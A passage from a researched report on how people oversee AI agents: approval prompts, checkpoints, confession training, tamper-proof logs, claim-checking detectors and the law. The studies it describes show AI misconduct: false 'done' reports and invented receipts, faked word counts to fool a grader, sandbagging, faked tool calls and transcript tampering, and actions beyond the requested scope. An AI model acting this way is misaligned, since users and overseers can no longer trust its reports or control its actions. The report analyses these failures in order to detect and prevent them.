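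Users complain about being interrupted too often and too rarely, sometimes in the same study. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted a prompt each time.

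About 77% of participants said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did when a request was unexpected. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

In the first study in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), seven of the eight participants disliked checking the agent's work only at the end, but one of the eight said that having to check every step would make the agent pointless, since doing the task alone would be better. The researchers then built a model that schedules a few checkpoints during the task, weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work. Of 48 people who tried both approaches, 39 preferred the checkpoints to a single check at the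 end, and tasks took 13.5% less time on average with the checkpoints.

Checkpoints save the most time when one error makes all the later steps wrong. If each of 30 steps has a 98% chance of success, the chain succeeds about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), and a user who checks only at the end may have to search all 30 steps. Most of the shop owner's rows don't depend on each other, so a checkpoint would mainly help with shared assumptions such as the one about Marlow Paper. The experiment's tasks contained planted errors copied from real failures, and people might like checkpoints less if they usually found nothing.

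A checkpoint should show the actual result as well as the agent's description of it. In the first study, the most frequent error was a mismatch between the two. One agent's activity list gave July 4 as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed the agent had selected July 9.

### Grouped questions and personal rules

Grouping questions reduces the number of interruptions. An agent working for a shop could draft 20 emails to suppliers, finish the rest of a spreadsheet, and then ask once whether to send the emails. This works because nothing irreversible happens while the agent waits. It doesn't work for urgent decisions, such as whether to buy a ticket before the fare expires. Users can also miss a bad email among 19 good ones if a single button approves them all, so the agent should point out any unusual emails, such as one to a supplier the shop has never written to.

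People also differ in how often they want to be asked, and adjustable thresholds can account for this. LookOut let users set one probability at which it would ask and another at which it would act. Few people think in probabilities, though, and today's agents tend to offer a cruder choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control.

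*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language rules with 113 people who worked outside the software industry, making it the most relevant experiment for non-experts. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of these went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action, and another saw only the actions that an AI model had picked out. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, including spending money and deleting things.

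| | Approved every action | AI chose what to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked the least. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions. Every action involving private information was out of scope, so choosing "never" for those actions would not have blocked anything in scope, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

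Better-targeted prompts didn't help people decide either. Out-of-scope actions accounted for 7 of the 10 prompts in the second group and 7 of the 18 in the first, but people in the second group blocked no more of them. Fewer false alarms saved people time, but they still had to decide whether they wanted each action.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. The day was also simulated, with no real money or messages at stake. The rules group blocked clearly less than the group asked to approve every action, but the difference between the rules group and the AI-screened group was less certain.

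Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. The shop owner could let the agent write to existing suppliers, require it to ask before contacting anyone new, and forbid payments. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the work continues unless the user has cancelled it. A countdown is a form of notification, and it protects the owner only if they are looking at the screen.

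## Evidence that does not rest on the agent's word

Prompts and final reports help only if they describe the work correctly, and the agent that may have gone off task usually writes the description. An agent that invents 20 receipt numbers also decides whether to tell the shop owner. Developers can try to make the agent more candid, take evidence from records it didn't write, or have a separate system compare its report with its actions.

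### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training models to admit their shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or hard judgment calls. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

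In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even though the counts were wrong, which could fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the requirement. The bracketed figures, like the invented receipt numbers, looked like proof that the model had done the work.

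OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this is a share of all cases, the proportion of violations it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. That proportion would be about 9% (4.4 ÷ 50) if the model misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

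A model could presumably learn to lie in its confession too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should usually earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it does better by cheating. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but if the model admits to cheating, it can easily show how, and the grader can easily check this. As long as an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, the model does better by telling the truth.

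OpenAI tested this by using the same weak grader for the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. The tasks involved word counts, though, where violations are easy to spot. It would be harder for a model to recognize and admit that it had misread a tax rule.

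In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to admit failing an objective and less likely to say they were unsure. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it did so to avoid scoring too high. The researchers also showed confessions to a monitor that looks for misbehavior. The confessions helped on some tests, but in many cases the monitor did better with the model's written reasoning.

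When a model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood the instructions or not realized it had made a mistake. This weakness is serious for ordinary users, because many false reports seem to be claims the agent never checked. Confessions are better suited to detecting deliberate cheating. In the *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) experiments, nearly every agent that cheated knew it was cheating, but what the agents told the user varied widely by model.

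Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as making up citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% at most. None of these models had OpenAI's confession training, so the figures don't show how often a model with that training would confess falsely. But a false confession could send the shop owner looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

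Confession training also changes the model that does the work, which could in theory make it worse at the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an add-on that stays switched off while the main model writes its answer.

### Candor by accident

When training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, how often it does so can depend on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times to combine four numbers into a target number. The model could already report failure, and the training rewarded only correct answers. The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

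Tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations could change the share of admitted failures. That share ranged from 19% to 85% when only the grouping of the calculations changed and the data and their order stayed the same.

In another test, the researchers trained the model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question." Without a rule for when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across the trained models. When the researchers tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that developers who want candor should train for it explicitly.

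These were small models, and task success also varied more in the larger ones that Feng and colleagues tested. Still, an update could make an agent less candid while its benchmark scores stayed the same. A shop owner who had learned to trust the old version's admissions would have no warning of the change.

### Records from outside the agent

Even a candid agent's report is still its own account of its work. The software that runs the agent could generate part of the report instead. For the expense sheet, it could count the receipts the agent opened and print "Receipts opened: 180" above the agent's message, regardless of what the agent wrote.

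| Evidence | What it could show the shop owner | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from an outside service | A supplier's system received a request for a receipt | Work that didn't involve that service |
| File comparison | Every cell the agent changed | Whether a new receipt number is real |
| Screenshot | What was on the screen at one moment | Anything off the screen, or changed later |
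| Replay | The search the agent ran, with the same filters | A better place to search |
| Link from a claim to the log | The receipt the agent opened for row 62 | Whether it was the right receipt |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that requires a source for every claim. If an agent claims that a family's house fund has a goal of $20,000, it must say where that figure appears in the family's budget. The software then looks up the figure itself and compares it with the claim. For claims that need interpretation, a separate AI model receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the agent can't sway it with an explanation. In one example, the system rejects the agent's claim to have emailed a report because it can't retrieve the source the agent cited. The system could also catch an invented receipt, although an agent might cite a genuine receipt from a different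 purchase.

The log also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the incident in which agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The investigation found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. These rates come from an extreme case and don't apply to expense sheets, but they are a good reason for the precaution.

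A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but not that the record was correct to begin with. *CATP* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for the permissions an agent receives, acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the computer running the agent was trustworthy.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes having the outside service sign instead. When an agent contacted a hotel's booking system, the hotel would sign a record of the exchange, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost item's location. In the case of the traveler who wanted a quiet room, the hotel's records would contain no request for one, whatever the agent had reported.

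Figuera acknowledges that an agent that never contacts a service leaves no receipt, that a dishonest service could help fake one, and that services currently have little reason to issue them. The receipts would also contain coded fingerprints of what the agent sent and received instead of the content itself, so the owner might learn that a request succeeded but not what it was. For now, an airline's confirmation email serves a similar purpose, though it is less reliable if the agent can write or delete messages in the same mailbox.

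People can notice a missing record only if they know it should exist. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) therefore had their system commit to a list of 30 assignments before any work began. When they withheld the final receipt for one assignment, the system's verdict on whether the records were complete changed from "pass" to "inconclusive". The shop owner already has a list like this, because the 200 expense lines existed before the agent started, but someone who asks an agent to "tidy up my mailbox" has no such list.

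### When genuine evidence doesn't support the claim

Real evidence can mislead if it concerns something slightly different from the claim. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to update a proposed change to a software project. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposal hadn't changed. A log would have shown that the tests and the upload were both real.

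Another agent reported that a new fix was running and "healthy". The health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. The shop owner would face the same problem if the agent attached a real March receipt from Marlow Paper to an April purchase. The link would open and the supplier would be right, so a quick look could easily make the owner more confident in a wrong row.

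Yang and colleagues suggest that, for each important claim, an agent should state what the claim is about, how it checked the claim, which record supports it and what remains unchecked. For example, one agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the real program, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. It froze when the user tried it. The researchers' improved report gives the test result and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked," so the user knows what to try next. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

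### Comparing the report with the work

Few shop owners will compare 200 claims with a log, but another AI system can. Yang and colleagues built one for coding agents, called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report, compare them with the agent's records and explain any mismatch. In one case, it flagged an agent's claim of "infinite scroll" on a page that had a "Load more" button instead.

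The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims they had already judged themselves:

| | False or unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a one-line request | 60% | 79% |

The results are good, but they depend partly on how common false claims were in the test. The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were false or unsupported. If only one in 50 had been, only about 44% of FaithDetector's flags would have been correct at the same error rates. The researchers also caution that their own judgments may share errors with the detector's.

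FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so it wouldn't flag a report that left out the 20 missing receipts, or an accurate report of something the user never wanted. A fuller check would start from the request. The owner asked for a receipt for each of 200 lines, and the agent opened 180 but reported 200. The owner should get a message such as "The agent didn't open a receipt for these 20 rows", with a link to each row, because a warning that the report "may be unfaithful" would leave the owner to find the rows.

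The system could also send the mismatch back to the agent before the owner sees anything. This might save time. After a developer challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. But the agent might fix the report without fixing the work. Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it, and that rewarding agents only for the absence of false claims encourages them to report less.

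A check at the end also comes too late to stop a payment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that can stop an agent or alert a person while it works, particularly when the stakes are high or the action is irreversible. It cautions that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm users or miss important failures. Monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning may also become less effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

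### Who should do the checking

Someone still has to act on the evidence. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, it promised users, "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh, in their July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, quote this promise as an example of treating the user as the safety mechanism. They argue that users who lack the knowledge to supervise an agent become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures that others' decisions made likely.

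Passi and Singh propose dividing responsibility between an agent's builders and the organizations that deploy it. Builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They should also adapt what they show to the user, since an expert may need a detailed log while a novice needs alerts and simple summaries. Deployers should give supervisors enough time and training, and the authority to stop the agent.

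This division makes sense in the laboratory where they did their fieldwork. It fits a shop less well, because the owner is both the user and the deployer and has nobody else to provide the time or the training. Much of the burden would then fall on the builder.

There is a good case for user control, though. Only the owner knows whether Marlow Paper and MP Trading are the same supplier, or whether a purchase date will do when a photo is blurred. A company that made these choices for its users would sometimes get them wrong, and might choose whatever made its product seem effortless. Some people also want the final say, such as those who refused to give blanket permission in the survey by Salerno and colleagues.

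But having control doesn't guarantee that people can use it well. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules felt very much in control but let most of the out-of-scope actions through. Deciding what the agent should do is also different from being responsible for finding out what it did. The owner can answer the question about Marlow Paper in seconds but can't create a tamper-proof log, which a developer can build once for everyone. If a million users each spent 15 minutes checking one job by hand, they would spend 250,000 hours in total.

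It therefore seems reasonable to leave the choices to users and make developers responsible for the evidence. But a developer who has to pay for every failure might add more approval prompts, which would move the burden back to the user without making the work safer.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and must be able to override or stop the system.

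Awareness alone may not achieve much. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew their aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, whereas an agent may have acted before anyone makes a decision.

The Act covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under Article 14, but one that matches a shop's receipts normally wouldn't.

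The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

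Consumer law can apply to a much wider range of agents. On March 9, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for example to process refunds. The CMA explains that a business is responsible for an agent's illegal actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate customers.

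This protects a customer who is told about a refund that never happened. It is less comforting for a shop owner who uses an agent to answer customers, because the owner is responsible for work they may not be able to judge. The guidance doesn't cover agents that act for consumers, such as one that buys its user the wrong ticket.

Liability also helps only people who discover the problem and can prove it. An owner who learns from a tax audit two years later that 20 receipts never existed would need the agent's log from the day of the job. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organizations insist on access to such logs and on clear rules for how long the supplier keeps them. A shop owner is unlikely to get such terms from Meta or OpenAI, but can keep the original spreadsheet and, if the product allows it, a copy of the log.
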